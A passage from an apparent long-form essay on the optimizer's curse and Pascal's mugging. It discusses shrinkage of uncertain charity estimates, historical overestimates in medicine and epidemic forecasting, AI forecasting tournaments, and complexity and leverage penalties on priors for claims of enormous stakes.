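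Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. The curse is weaker when the options differ in value, because the option that looks best is then more likely to be the best. When the true values are one unit apart, the chosen option's estimate is too high by 0.54 on average. Smith and Winkler gave that figure in a 2007 correction, after finding a simulation mistake behind the 0.22 they first reported. The curse is worse when there are more options. With 30 equally good ones, the highest estimate is too high by about two standard deviations (Luke Muehlhauser, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, 2011).

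Choosing the option with the highest estimate can still be the right decision. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes this point in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), where he describes the curse as naive over-optimism about the chosen option's value. If all the estimates are equally reliable, shrinkage lowers the highest ones without changing the ranking.

The order does change when some estimates are less reliable than others. The blogger titotal (2026), in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated an evaluator who ranks 30 charities by lives saved per million dollars. The true values had a standard deviation of 100 lives. The errors had a standard deviation of 50 for half the charities, which titotal called grounded, and 200 for the other half, the speculative ones. Speculative charities were no better on average, but one of them topped the ranking 93% of the time, and most of those choices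 were wrong. An evaluator who ignored the speculative charities and picked the grounded one with the highest estimate would have saved nearly twice as many lives.

Smith and Winkler's remedy uses the same weight that Amodei derived, which depends on the size of the error relative to the spread of true values. A grounded estimate gets a weight of 1/(1 + (50/100)²), or 0.8, and a speculative estimate gets 1/(1 + (200/100)²), or 0.2. A speculative charity must therefore score four times as high as a grounded one to rank equally. After this correction, the simulated evaluator chose correctly between the two leading candidates about 75% of the time. The winning estimate was also as likely to be too low as too high, so it needed no further discount for having won.

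When reliability varies this much, a very high score can be a bad sign. A commenter on the forum version of *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cited a 2012 paper in which Denrell and Liu argued that top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability. The commenter worried that this applies to comparisons across causes, since people are much less certain about the value of AI safety research than about the short-term benefits of giving poor people cash. AI safety research could rank first because it is valuable or because its estimate has the most room for error.

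### Can evaluators make the correction in practice?

Muehlhauser called the Bayesian remedy straightforward, which is true in a simulation but not for real charities. Evaluators see only estimates of a charity's value, so they can't easily tell how much of the variation between charities is real and how much is error. The estimates may also share errors. If they all rely on the same false assumption and are wrong by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, and titotal points out that an evaluator who treats such errors as independent will correct too much.

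Chris Smith, a former GiveWell analyst who was mostly in charge of its main cost-effectiveness models, argues in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* that donors usually lack the records of past predictions and results that a well-grounded prior requires. If they invent a prior instead, they replace a hard problem with a simple procedure that needs something they don't have. He considers this a "wrong-way reduction", a supposed solution that turns out to be more troublesome than the original problem.

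Smith illustrates the difficulty by trying to estimate the chance that someone will emulate a whole human brain within his lifetime. He first thinks of 1 in 10,000, then on reflection 1 in 100, and compromises on 1 in 1,000. He doubts that a number produced this way belongs in the same formula as the odds of a coin toss. He also objects to Karnofsky calling his intuition a prior. Smith argues that anyone who really had a prior could draw it and do the calculation, yet Karnofsky says such explicit calculations are rarely reasonable. Smith thinks Karnofsky is simply recommending critical thinking, which has no general formula.

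These doubts count against the estimates that need correcting at least as much as against precise corrections. A donor who can't say whether a probability is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000 has no well-grounded prior or expected value. Smith advises looking at an opportunity through several different models, and funding some projects whose results people can observe, so that they learn which models work.

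GiveWell has taken a middle course. It says in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* that it mostly guards against the curse by sceptically adjusting the main inputs to its models, for example by bringing the reported effect of vitamin A supplements closer to what it finds plausible. For deworming, where almost all the evidence of higher incomes comes from follow-ups to a single experiment, titotal reports that GiveWell multiplies the effect by 0.13. Adding a separate correction for the curse would partly count the same doubt twice. But titotal suspects that GiveWell still treats two estimates as equally credible once it has examined them equally closely, even if one remains far more uncertain.

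People can also cap the influence of weak arguments without calculating anything. A comment on the forum version of *The best cause will disappoint you* quotes a description of "cluster thinking", which combines many perspectives and limits the weight of each. A weak argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as global poverty then counts for no more than a weak argument that it is 10 times as promising. This resembles the column of the table in which the error grows as √X and the adjusted value levels off. Cluster thinking can protect a donor from an absurd number, but it also treats a true factor of 100,000 like a factor of 10 until someone finds better evidence.

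### Pascal plans for the next mugger

The errors so far have been in the size of a benefit, but Russell applies similar reasoning to errors in very small probabilities, using the example of the friend who helps Pascal plan for future muggers. Suppose that, given how they look and behave, half of all muggers have a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of being honest and the other half have a 1 in 10²⁰ chance. Pascal guesses which type he has met, and he is right half the time whichever type it is. Whatever he guesses, the average chance that the mugger is honest is therefore about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷.

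Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day to him. Each mugger asks him to estimate the probability that the mugger will keep his promise, then promises just enough happy days to make the trade look like a 50% profit. Suppose the actual probability is 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ whichever estimate Pascal gives. If he says 10⁻¹⁶, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days. That offer is really worth 0.75 days, so Pascal should plan to refuse. If he says 10⁻²⁰, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10²⁰ days. That offer is worth about 7,500 days, so Pascal should plan to accept, even though this mugger seems less trustworthy.

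The result is odd but not a mistake. Pascal learns nothing about the mugger from his own suspicion, yet the mugger promises 10,000 times as much because of it. The friend adds that surprisingly low estimates are more likely to be too low than too high, and the reverse is true of surprisingly high ones, so shrinkage moves both toward the average.

Pascal objects that if his guesses are worthless, he should ignore them and stick to 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. He would then expect a 50% profit from every mugger and should accept every offer. His friend replies that real judgments of character have some value, so Pascal ought to adjust his estimate a little, though he may adjust it by the wrong amount.

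In Russell's more realistic model, Pascal's prior for the probability that a mugger is honest is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 10⁻¹⁶ with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. His estimates of that probability have errors of three orders of magnitude. Russell reports that Pascal should divide an estimate of 10⁻¹² by 225, and so refuse a mugger who offers what looks like a hundredfold return.

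The model's assumptions don't lead to that figure. The prior has a variance of 4 and the error a variance of 9, so the estimate gets a weight of 4/13. The adjusted median is 10 to the power of (9 × −16 + 4 × −12)/13, or about 10⁻¹⁴·⁸, roughly a 600-fold cut. But expected value depends on the mean. The remaining uncertainty has a variance of 36/13, and its upper tail makes the mean about 1,500 times the median, or 2.6 × 10⁻¹². Pascal should therefore raise his estimate 2.6-fold and accept the offer of a hundredfold return.

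| Pascal's estimate | Adjusted median | Adjusted mean | Change from estimate to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | about 9 times lower |
| 10⁻¹² | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2.6 × 10⁻¹² | 2.6 times higher |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ | about 1,500 times higher |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ | about 900,000 times higher |

Only estimates above about 10⁻¹¹·⁴, the mean of Pascal's prior, come down. That mean is 40,000 times the median of 10⁻¹⁶. Pascal thinks a typical mugger has about one chance in ten quadrillion of being honest, but he admits he could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. That uncertainty raises the average probability far above his typical figure and makes him an easier target. To resist most muggers, he would need a narrower prior or one in which larger promises are less credible. Russell's model does not link the size of a promise to its probability.

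### Do priors rule out existential-risk charities?

In a 2011 post, Karnofsky mentioned people who thought that charities working against extinction must be the best, because almost any chance of saving humanity would be worth more than what other charities could achieve. Many readers took his model as a general argument against such charities. A 2013 reply on LessWrong argued that the model reaches this conclusion only by assuming that very large benefits are almost impossible.

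Asteroid surveys provide a test case. Impacts as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs occur about once in 100 million years, so the chance of one in any century is about one in a million. Surveys costing roughly $100 million ruled out an imminent one. If people would have deflected any asteroid the surveys found, and the world's population is rounded up to 10 billion, the surveys saved an expected 10,000 living people, or one life per $10,000. They also saved a millionth of the expected value of humanity's future. Aid charities could save a life for about $1,000, a tenth of that price. The surveys were still the better use of money if humanity's whole future matters more than about nine times as much as everyone now alive.

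If the future could hold ten quadrillion people and they all count equally, then by the same calculation the surveys are about 100,000 times as cost-effective as aid. To prefer aid because of a magnitude discount, a sceptic has to give the calculation less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of being right. Its numbers may be rough, but it's hard to see which of them deserves that much doubt.

A normal prior would also have misled people in the past. Vaccination in poor countries can save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charities that save lives in rich ones, yet a bell curve gives a result seven standard deviations above average less than one chance in 500 billion. The same prior also has a strange implication for humanity's future. If humanity has a reasonable chance of lasting for millions of years, some cheap precautions against extinction must be immensely valuable. Anyone certain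 that no charity can be immensely valuable must therefore be nearly certain that humanity will not last that long, and a bell curve fitted to ordinary charities is poor evidence for that.

The reply also warned against counting the prior twice. Shrinkage is meant for estimates based only on the new evidence. A careful analyst may already have lowered an estimate because most projects fail, and a reader who lowers it again for the same reason will end up too pessimistic. Double counting is less of a concern with a fundraiser's figure, which probably hasn't been lowered in this way.

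Karnofsky answered that he had only ever thought priors count decisively against a charity that makes no strong case for its ability to help and relies on the enormous value of even a tiny chance of success, not against existential-risk charity in general. His prior concerned how much better one action is than another, and he did not mean to give any particular catastrophe an extremely low probability. Suppose one project has a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of saving 10³⁰ lives and another has a 50% chance of saving one. The calculated ratio of their expected values could be wrong because the first project's chance of success is lower than it seems, or because the second project has unnoticed benefits. For example, a person whom an aid charity saves may go on to help others, which also has some small chance of affecting the distant future.

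Indirect benefits make the gap less extreme, but the reply tried to estimate one of them, earlier settlement of space, and found it small. Suppose that a country of 100 million people brings settlement forward by a month. Each person then accounts for about 25 milliseconds of that month. If a year's delay puts one in about six billion reachable galaxies out of humanity's reach, saving one life there is worth as much to the long-term future as reducing the chance of extinction by roughly 10⁻¹⁹. A billion dollars spent on aid at $1,000 per life would then be worth as much as reducing extinction risk by about 1 in 8 trillion. But that estimate counts only speed, and the growth that follows from saving lives could also make the world safer or more dangerous, by amounts nobody has measured.

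Karnofsky also argued that evidence can overcome an extremely low prior. If someone announces a whole number picked at random between 1 and 10¹⁰⁰, listeners will probably believe the announcement even though that number had almost no chance of being picked, because a mistake or a lie would also be very unlikely to produce it. Claims of enormous stakes are different because people who exaggerate tend to choose enormous numbers. A charity that makes such a claim therefore needs evidence that would be unlikely to exist if the claim were false.

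Much then depends on whether the probability of having an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises, which Karnofsky considered the crucial question. Even if it does, ordinary evidence may be enough for a larger claim to match a smaller one in expected value. Under one such power law, for example, one charity in 1,000 can save at least 1,000 lives per million dollars, and one in a million can save at least 100,000. An aid charity that claims to save 1,000 lives needs a likelihood ratio of about 100,000 to make its claim 99% probable. An extinction-risk charity that claims to save 100,000 starts from a prior a thousand times lower, but it needs a likelihood ratio of only about 10,000 to match the aid charity's expected value, because its claim has to be only 1% probable.

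## Have very large claims usually turned out to be exaggerated?

The right discount for a large estimate depends on how often large errors occur relative to large true values, and past claims offer some evidence about that. Medical researchers have compared thousands of early results with later ones. Charity evaluators and disaster forecasters have fewer checked cases, and people often check a claim because it already looks wrong.

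### A hundredfold error in a health estimate

*Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a reference work backed by the World Bank and funded mainly by the Gates Foundation, ranked treatment for intestinal worms as the second most cost-effective health measure. It put the cost at $3.41 per disability-adjusted life year, or roughly per year of healthy life saved. GiveWell spent months tracing the calculation, obtained the spreadsheet behind it, and found five errors, which it described in *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* (2011). Correcting them raised the cost to $326.43, almost a hundred times the published figure.

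Nearly all of the supposed benefit came from curing one symptom, cognitive impairment caused by roundworm. The spreadsheet put the share of children aged 5 to 14 in Latin America with this symptom at about 22%, when the right figure was about 0.23%. It was about 20 times too high because it included children who were only at risk, and another five times too high because their number was divided by too small a population. Someone had also switched two entries in the official list of disability weights, where 1 is as bad as death, so a mild impairment scored 0.463 instead of 0.024. Together, the errors multiplied the estimated harm from this symptom in this age group by about 1,850. The overall estimate was inflated by less because treatment also relieves other symptoms.

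A simple comparison with official figures would have exposed the problem. The spreadsheet's figures implied that the symptom caused 11.2 million DALYs a year among Latin American children, but the official total for roundworm worldwide was 915,000. The chapter had 18 authors, including many of the leading experts on these infections, and several well-known organisations had repeated the estimate.

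Some of the mistakes made deworming look worse. In GiveWell (2011), correcting the duration of symptoms from another worm lowered the estimated cost from $529 to $326, and allowing for long-term effects lowered it to $138. GiveWell's best estimate was $30 to $80, so the published figure was probably too low by a factor of about 9 to 23.

The same reference work also misplaced a decimal point in its estimate for schistosomiasis, another worm disease, printing $3.36–$6.92 per DALY instead of $336–$692. Jonah Sinick, a GiveWell volunteer, then independently estimated the figure at about $28–$70, partly because newer research had found the disease to be more severe. If he was right, the printed figure was about ten times too low and the intended one about ten times too high.

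These cases can't show how often such estimates are wrong. GiveWell examined the roundworm figure partly because it didn't fit other evidence and partly because it ranked so high, where the optimizer's curse makes errors more likely. The deworming estimates were also the only ones in the book that GiveWell had enough information to examine in depth. Some extraordinary claims about aid are true. In comments on a GiveWell post, Toby Ord and the researcher Carl Shulman cited smallpox vaccination and the Green Revolution, which spread higher-yielding crops.

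### Very large effects in medicine

Medicine provides a better sample because researchers can examine a whole database of results, including those nobody found suspicious. John Ioannidis wanted to quantify anecdotes about major treatment effects that didn't last, according to Stanford Medicine's *Studies reporting 'very large' effects of new medical interventions frequently wrong* (2012). He and his colleagues used the Cochrane Database, a collection of reviews that combine trials of the same treatment.

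In *Empirical Evaluation of Very Large Treatment Effects of Medical Interventions* (2012), Pereira, Horwitz and Ioannidis looked at 85,002 comparisons of treatments. They defined a very large effect as a statistically significant odds ratio of at least 5, meaning the odds of an outcome were at least five times as high in one group as in the other. The first published trial found an effect that large in 9.7% of the comparisons, and a later trial found one in another 6.1%.

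They then studied a random sample of these cases. When they combined each trial that had found a very large effect with others on the same question, the effect shrank in 90% of cases where the first trial had found it and in 98% where a later trial had. Where the first trial had found the effect, the median odds ratio was 11.88 in that trial alone and 4.20 in the combined results. Where a later trial had found it, the median dropped from 10.02 to 2.60. If 10% of patients recover without treatment, an odds ratio of 11.88 means that 57% would recover with it, and an odds ratio of 4.20 means that 32% would. The treatment would still be very good, but much less impressive than it first seemed.

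Most of the striking trials were small. Half of the first trials recorded no more than 18 events, such as deaths or recoveries, so a few lucky patients could greatly change the result. The effect remained very large, with strong statistical support, in only 46 of the 500 sampled topics once other trials were added. None of the 46 concerned deaths. Across the whole database, Pereira and colleagues found only one treatment with a large, well-supported benefit for survival, a machine that supplies oxygen to the blood of newborns with severe breathing failure.

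Combining trials understates how much a very large effect shrinks, because the combined result still includes the trial that found it. Nagendran, Pereira and colleagues avoided this in *Very large treatment effects in randomised trials as an empirical marker* by comparing early trials with a single large trial that came later. They found only 44 suitable pairs. The later trial found a smaller effect in 43 of them, and in 19 it found no statistically significant effect in the same direction. But when chance alone would produce such a strong early result less than once in 1,000 tries, the later trial confirmed the direction in 19 of 21 cases.

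Data from ordinary clinical trials help to show whether large claims shrink more than modest ones. *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials* (van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues, 2023) took the main result from each of 23,551 trials and divided the estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of its likely random error. These ratios vary partly because treatments differ and partly by chance. Since the size of the chance part is known, the researchers could subtract it to estimate how large the real effects were. By their estimate, a typical trial had only a 13% chance of detecting the effect it was studying.

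Van Zwet and colleagues found that, among statistically significant results, the median estimate was 1.29 times the true effect. It was 1.56 times the true effect when the evidence was only just significant, and 1.16 times when it was very strong. For outcomes such as death or recovery, they measured effects by the logarithm of the odds ratio. On the same scale, the medians from Pereira and colleagues imply that very large effects were overstated by a factor of about 1.7 in first trials and 2.4 in later ones. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different methods, but very large claims do seem to have been exaggerated more than typical ones.

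The exaggeration is milder when researchers don't single out striking results. *The Impact of Study Size on COVID‐19 Treatment Outcomes* (2026) compared small trials with large ones and found that the small trials' odds ratios were on average 15% more favourable. The gap was 19% for small trials published before the first large one. Doctors who had to act on early evidence would therefore have overestimated treatments somewhat, but by far less than a factor of a hundred.

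### Forecasts of mass death

Mad cow disease, or BSE, spread through British cattle in the 1980s. In 1996, scientists reported a new fatal brain disease in people, variant CJD, which probably came from eating infected beef. In 2000 (Ingham 2003), the epidemiologist Roy Anderson and his colleagues estimated that variant CJD would kill between 63 and 136,000 people in the UK. NCJDRSU (2025), the UK's surveillance unit for the disease, counted 178 definite or probable cases up to the end of 2023.

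The upper figure of 136,000 was about 760 times too high, but the outcome fell within the range. Anderson told Prospect magazine that his team hadn't known how infectious the material was or how long the disease took to develop, and that in a normal world they would not have published. Quoting only the upper figure was an exaggeration, but the full range accurately reflected how little anyone knew. The count could still rise, because studies of removed tonsils and appendixes suggest that between one in 2,000 and one in 5,000 people in Britain carry the infection, and a related disease in Papua New Guinea has taken decades to appear in some victims.

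The best-known forecast of the 2014 Ebola epidemic overestimated reported cases by a factor of about 26. In September of that year, *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, by Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, projected about 550,000 reported cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after a correction for unreported cases. West Africa had about 21,000 reported cases around that date. The overestimate is slightly larger without the cases in Guinea, which the model didn't cover. Risk and Resilience Hub, a website about preparing for emergencies, called the forecast an overestimate of more than 65 times, but it compared the projection that includes unreported cases with a count that leaves them out.

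Projections like this are very sensitive to the growth rate because growth compounds. The model projected about 8,000 reported cases at the end of September, so reaching 550,000 in 16 weeks required the number to double about every 18 days. Doubling every 30 days would have produced only about 106,000. Meltzer and colleagues warned that it might be better to limit such projections to about three months.

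They also said that the high figures assumed no further action, and would become "very unlikely" as governments carried out the plans they had announced. The model included a scenario in which 70% of patients were isolated or in treatment by late December. The blog emptywheel (2015) put that scenario's total at nearly 10,000 reported cases, or 25,000 to 30,000 including unreported ones. The actual number of reported cases was about twice this more hopeful projection.

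The warning probably helped to prevent the outcome it described. In *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues, who were judging their own work, recall that US officials relied partly on the projections when they recommended a rapid increase in aid. By March 2015, ten countries had supplied about $2.2 billion. Nobody can observe how the epidemic would have gone without the aid, so the projection of 550,000 remains untested. Suppose ten forecasters each warn correctly that a million people will die unless governments act, and governments prevent eight of the disasters. Anyone who only compares the forecasts with the death tolls will wrongly count eight exaggerations.

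Experts underestimated AIDS. The Los Angeles Times' *AIDS Epidemic Worsening, Agency Finds* (1992) reported that the World Health Organization (WHO) had predicted in 1988 a total of 15 to 20 million adult infections by 2000, but by 1992 thought the world might reach that total in the mid or late 1990s. By the end of 2000, AIDS had killed 21.8 million people. According to Health24's *Researchers stunned by rapid HIV spread*, the epidemic had twice as many victims as WHO experts had projected in 1991. Peter Piot, who led the UN's AIDS programme, said one mistake was expecting an earlier peak. He told AIDS Alert International that no model had predicted a national infection rate as high as Botswana's 35%.

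Later estimates of HIV infections were too high. The UN had relied on tests at prenatal clinics, which made infection seem more common than it was, and in 2004 it cut its estimate for Africa by 4.4 million, according to The Irish Times' *How was the Aids situation in Africa so greatly overstated?*. But the reduced figure was still 25 million, more than the World Health Organization had once expected to become infected worldwide by 2000.

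Among these three diseases, the worst overestimates were far larger errors than the underestimate. But three examples can't establish a pattern, and famous ones are a biased sample. A forecast of 1.4 million cases makes a good story when only 21,000 appear, and reporters tend to repeat the highest number in a forecast's range. The sample also leaves out disasters that nobody foresaw, because there is no forecast to check.

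### Forecasts of AI progress

A tournament avoids some of this bias because the organisers choose the questions before anyone knows the answers. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to predict developments in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease, along with the chance of human extinction. Some were experts in these fields and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probabilities that each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

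| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Actual score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Actual score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. They gave these four outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. The four questions are closely related, so they provide less evidence than four independent ones would. But marking down predictions of rapid AI progress, on the assumption that they were usually hype, would have made the error worse.

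The same people expected too much from climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million, so the forecasts were 32 and 60 times the true amount. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did. Applying a general rule that people exaggerate new technology would have made these forecasts more accurate but the ones about AI less accurate.

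Across the tournament as a whole, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, or another that continued the current trend, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that then didn't happen. This gives some support to a low prior for dramatic events. But where a trend is already steep, as it was in AI, the two rules give very different predictions.

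### The base rate, and where it runs out

The medical database provides the closest thing to a base rate. If a very large effect rests on one small trial, it has at least a 90% chance of being too high. But it should not be treated as zero, because 25 of the 44 later trials that Nagendran and colleagues examined found a significant effect in the same direction. Confirmation was much more likely when the early evidence was strong, so the size of a claim is a poor guide unless we also consider the quality of its evidence.

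Even after a discount of this kind, larger claims deserve more concern than smaller ones. In the log-normal model, which raises a claim to the power k, the medical medians correspond to values of k between about 0.4 and 0.6. If that pattern held for claims of any size, a claim a million times larger would still deserve roughly 250 to 4,000 times as much concern. The two claims would deserve equal concern only if belief fell a millionfold. Even the most inflated total here, the upper figure for variant CJD, was less than a thousand times too high.

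There is little reason to think the pattern continues indefinitely. An estimate of 10³⁸ lives is the product of many guesses about technology and space. Trillionfold errors may be common among such estimates, but nobody knows, because the largest outcomes anyone has checked involve tens of millions of people. A sceptic who discounts astronomical claims far more steeply needs an argument beyond the fact that smaller claims have often turned out to be exaggerated.

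Claims about extinction are hard to test for a different reason. If someone says that humanity has a 10% chance of dying out this century, survival is 90% likely under that claim and certain if there is no risk. The likelihood ratio is 0.9, so survival is hardly any evidence against the claim. If humanity did die out, nobody would be left to record that the forecast was correct, so a list of past extinction forecasts can contain only failures, however well founded some were.

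The largest estimates of the future's size cover millions or billions of years, so confirming them would take far longer than a human lifetime. In its tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the first 38 questions and their beliefs about existential risk, so their records on shorter-term questions don't yet show whose views of the distant future deserve trust. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom says that artificial general intelligence exists by then. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

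## How fast must belief fall as the claimed stakes grow?

Past exaggerations justify some doubt about large numbers, but not enough to stop a mugger who can always name a larger one. To stop him, belief in a claim about X lives has to fall at least as fast as 1/X. Yudkowsky and his readers looked for a reason it should fall that fast. They first considered how long such a claim takes to describe, and then how many people it puts under one person's control.

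### The complexity penalty

Formal versions of Occam's razor measure a hypothesis's complexity in bits, as the length of the shortest program that describes it (its Kolmogorov complexity), and halve its prior probability for each extra bit. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky gives the example of a hypothesis that takes 20 bits to describe. It starts with a probability of about one in a million and needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,048,576 to reach even odds.

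A prior that halves with each extra bit of description is strict enough to deal with many large offers. The claim that the mugger is a "Matrix Lord", who runs our world as a computer simulation, is short in English, but a full description would have to cover the physics of the world outside the simulation and the workings of the Lord's mind. If that takes more than 332 bits, the prior is below about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and an offer to save 10¹⁰⁰ lives is worth less than one life in expectation. Bostrom's mugger promised only 10¹⁸ happy days, and Yudkowsky would readily give a random stranger less than one chance in 10¹⁸ of being a Matrix Lord.

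| Lives promised | Bits of complexity that reduce the offer's expected value to one life |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 20 |
| 10³⁸ | 126 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ (a googol) | 332 |
| 10 to the power of a googol (a googolplex) | 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ |

The penalty fails at the last row because describing a Matrix Lord and a googolplex takes far fewer than a googol bits. If the whole story takes 10,000 bits, its prior is about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰, which removes only about 3,010 of the googol zeros in a googolplex. The number 3↑↑↑3 is far larger still, and a short program can define it.

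The difficulty would remain even without a mugger. Someone who maximises expected value has to add up an action's consequences under every hypothesis. This works for predictions, because no hypothesis can give an event a probability above 1, so the contributions shrink along with the priors. But the number of lives at stake has no upper limit. Suppose the nth hypothesis has a probability of 1/2ⁿ and implies that an action would save 4ⁿ lives. The contributions are 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, which have no finite total. Other hypotheses imply that the same action would kill vast numbers of people, so the total doesn't even have a definite sign. The person then has no way to compare paying the mugger with walking away or with any other action.

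Ordinary claims about the future of space don't cause this breakdown. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, and Yudkowsky thinks stakes on that scale pose no special problem for expected value. The sums fail only when hypotheses involve numbers that grow much faster than the length of their descriptions.

### De Blanc's theorem

A harsher complexity penalty would not help. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, Peter de Blanc (2007) considered an agent that gives a positive probability to every computable hypothesis consistent with its observations. The probabilities can take many forms, as long as a program can calculate a positive lower bound for each one. The agent also has a computable utility function, which scores each outcome by how good it is. De Blanc proved that if these scores have no limit, no untried action has a well-defined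 expected utility.

De Blanc's proof uses a function B(n), the largest output that any of the first n programs in a list of all possible programs produces before it stops. B(n) grows so fast that it overtakes every computable function infinitely often, including 1 divided by the minimum probability of a hypothesis. Each time B(n) overtakes this last function, he can construct a hypothesis that fits the evidence and has a utility of at least 1 divided by its probability. Its probability times its utility is therefore at least 1, and a sum with infinitely many terms that large never settles on a total.

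In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), de Blanc extended the result to an agent that acts repeatedly. This version assumes that utility depends on what the agent perceives, which he compared to caring about one's perception of one's family instead of the family itself. He suggested several ways out, such as considering fewer hypotheses, and thought the simplest might be to limit utility. But under such a limit, saving more lives would eventually add almost nothing, so anyone who wants to count all lives equally has to change the probabilities instead.

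That means giving up the computable minimum. In the LessWrong discussion *Can you find any reason why this is not a counterexample?*, one participant called the minimum a "weird constraint" because it requires a number for every program, even when nobody can tell whether the program describes a meaningful hypothesis. A prior that depends on how many lives are at stake breaks this constraint, because working out how many lives a program produces may require running it, and there is no general way to know whether it will stop.

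### Hanson's counting argument

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for such a prior in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2007 post. He proposed that situations in which many people are hurt correlate little with what any random person claims to be able to cause. When another commenter, Michael Vassar, said this was provable, Yudkowsky saw the strength of the argument and replied that if 3↑↑↑↑3 people exist, "they can't all have sole control over each other's existence."

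He later turned the idea into a numerical limit. Suppose someone counts as solely responsible for an event only if no more than 10 people's decisions led to it, and no more than 10 such events can determine how anyone's life turns out. Each person's fate then depends on at most 100 deciders. In a population of N people, there are at most 100N pairs of a decider and a person affected. Someone responsible for X people accounts for X of those pairs, so there can be at most 100N/X such people. A randomly chosen person therefore has at most a 100/X chance of being responsible for X others. Among 10 billion people, for example, no more than 1,000 can each be responsible in this sense for a billion lives.

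Yudkowsky used the term "leverage penalty" for a prior that reduces the probability of such an offer in proportion to the number of lives at stake. If an unsupported offer to save X lives has a 100/X chance of being real, its expected value is 100 lives, whether X is a million or a googolplex. Other improbable details in the offer reduce that value further.

The argument makes it improbable that any given person is one of the few whose decision determines whether a large disaster happens. It doesn't imply that large disasters are rare. Yudkowsky gave the example of the physicists who had to calculate whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They could not dismiss the possibility just because it would kill so many people, since the laws of physics don't depend on how many people an event would kill.

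### Why the leverage penalty needs a complexity penalty

Yudkowsky thinks a leverage penalty is not enough. In his example, a mugger offers to save 3↑↑↑3 people for $5, and his target gives the offer a probability of exactly 1/3↑↑↑3. On average, then, $5 saves one life, which is a good bargain. The target asks whether the mugger would save a five-hundredth as many people for a penny. The mugger agrees, and the offer becomes 500 times more probable, so the penny also saves one life on average, and the target pays it.

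A complexity penalty makes the bargain much worse. If the Matrix Lord story takes 100 bits to describe, the expected benefit falls from one life to about 10⁻³⁰ lives. The penalty also keeps the total expected benefit across all hypotheses finite. If every possible number of lives X had a probability of 1/X, each would contribute one expected life, and the total would be infinite. The probabilities would also add up to more than 1. Under the combined penalty, a hypothesis that takes k bits to describe and involves X lives gets a prior of at most 2⁻ᵏ × 100/X, so it contributes at most 100 × 2⁻ᵏ expected lives. With a suitable programming language, the factors 2⁻ᵏ add up to no more than 1, so all the hypotheses together contribute at most 100 expected lives.

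*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues Bostrom's dialogue to show that refusing each offer is easier than making the expected value summed over all possible offers converge. Pascal says that if the mugger promises x days of bliss, the chance that he will deliver is 1/(10⁶ × (x + 1,000)). That is about one in a billion for a single day, and no promise is worth more than a millionth of a day. The mugger then asks what handing over the wallet is worth before Pascal hears the promise. To answer, Pascal also needs a probability for each number of days the mugger might promise. He guesses 1/2ˣ for x days, and the total is on the order of a billionth of a day.

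The mugger's boss then arrives and says that whenever the mugger promises x days, 2ˣ of his colleagues silently promise the same. The growing number of colleagues cancels Pascal's 1/2ˣ, so each possible promise contributes nearly a millionth of a day once x is large, and the total is infinite. Pascal gives her story only one chance in 10¹⁸, but an infinite total divided by 10¹⁸ is still infinite. He can make the total finite by replacing x with 2ˣ in his original formula. The mugger objects that this is ad hoc, and Pascal admits that his only reason for the new formula is that it lets him keep his wallet.

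Pascal's mistake was to base his doubt on the size of each promise, when he stood to gain 2ˣ × x days in total. If his belief had fallen in proportion to that total, the boss's colleagues would have made no difference. The combined penalty works this way because it applies to everything a hypothesis puts at stake. But we still need a reason why belief should fall in proportion to the total. Pascal can't get one from experience, because he hasn't observed any muggers in the Seventh Dimension, where this one says he lives.

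### Is the penalty a fact about the world?

In ordinary cases, the leverage penalty is correct arithmetic. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that aliens will arrive next year and put a randomly chosen person in charge of the Earth. Each person's chance of being put in charge is then one in a million divided by the 8 billion people the aliens could pick. A mugger who claims to control X lives is describing a situation that involves X people, and his target can likewise ask why she, of all those people, is the one who gets to decide.

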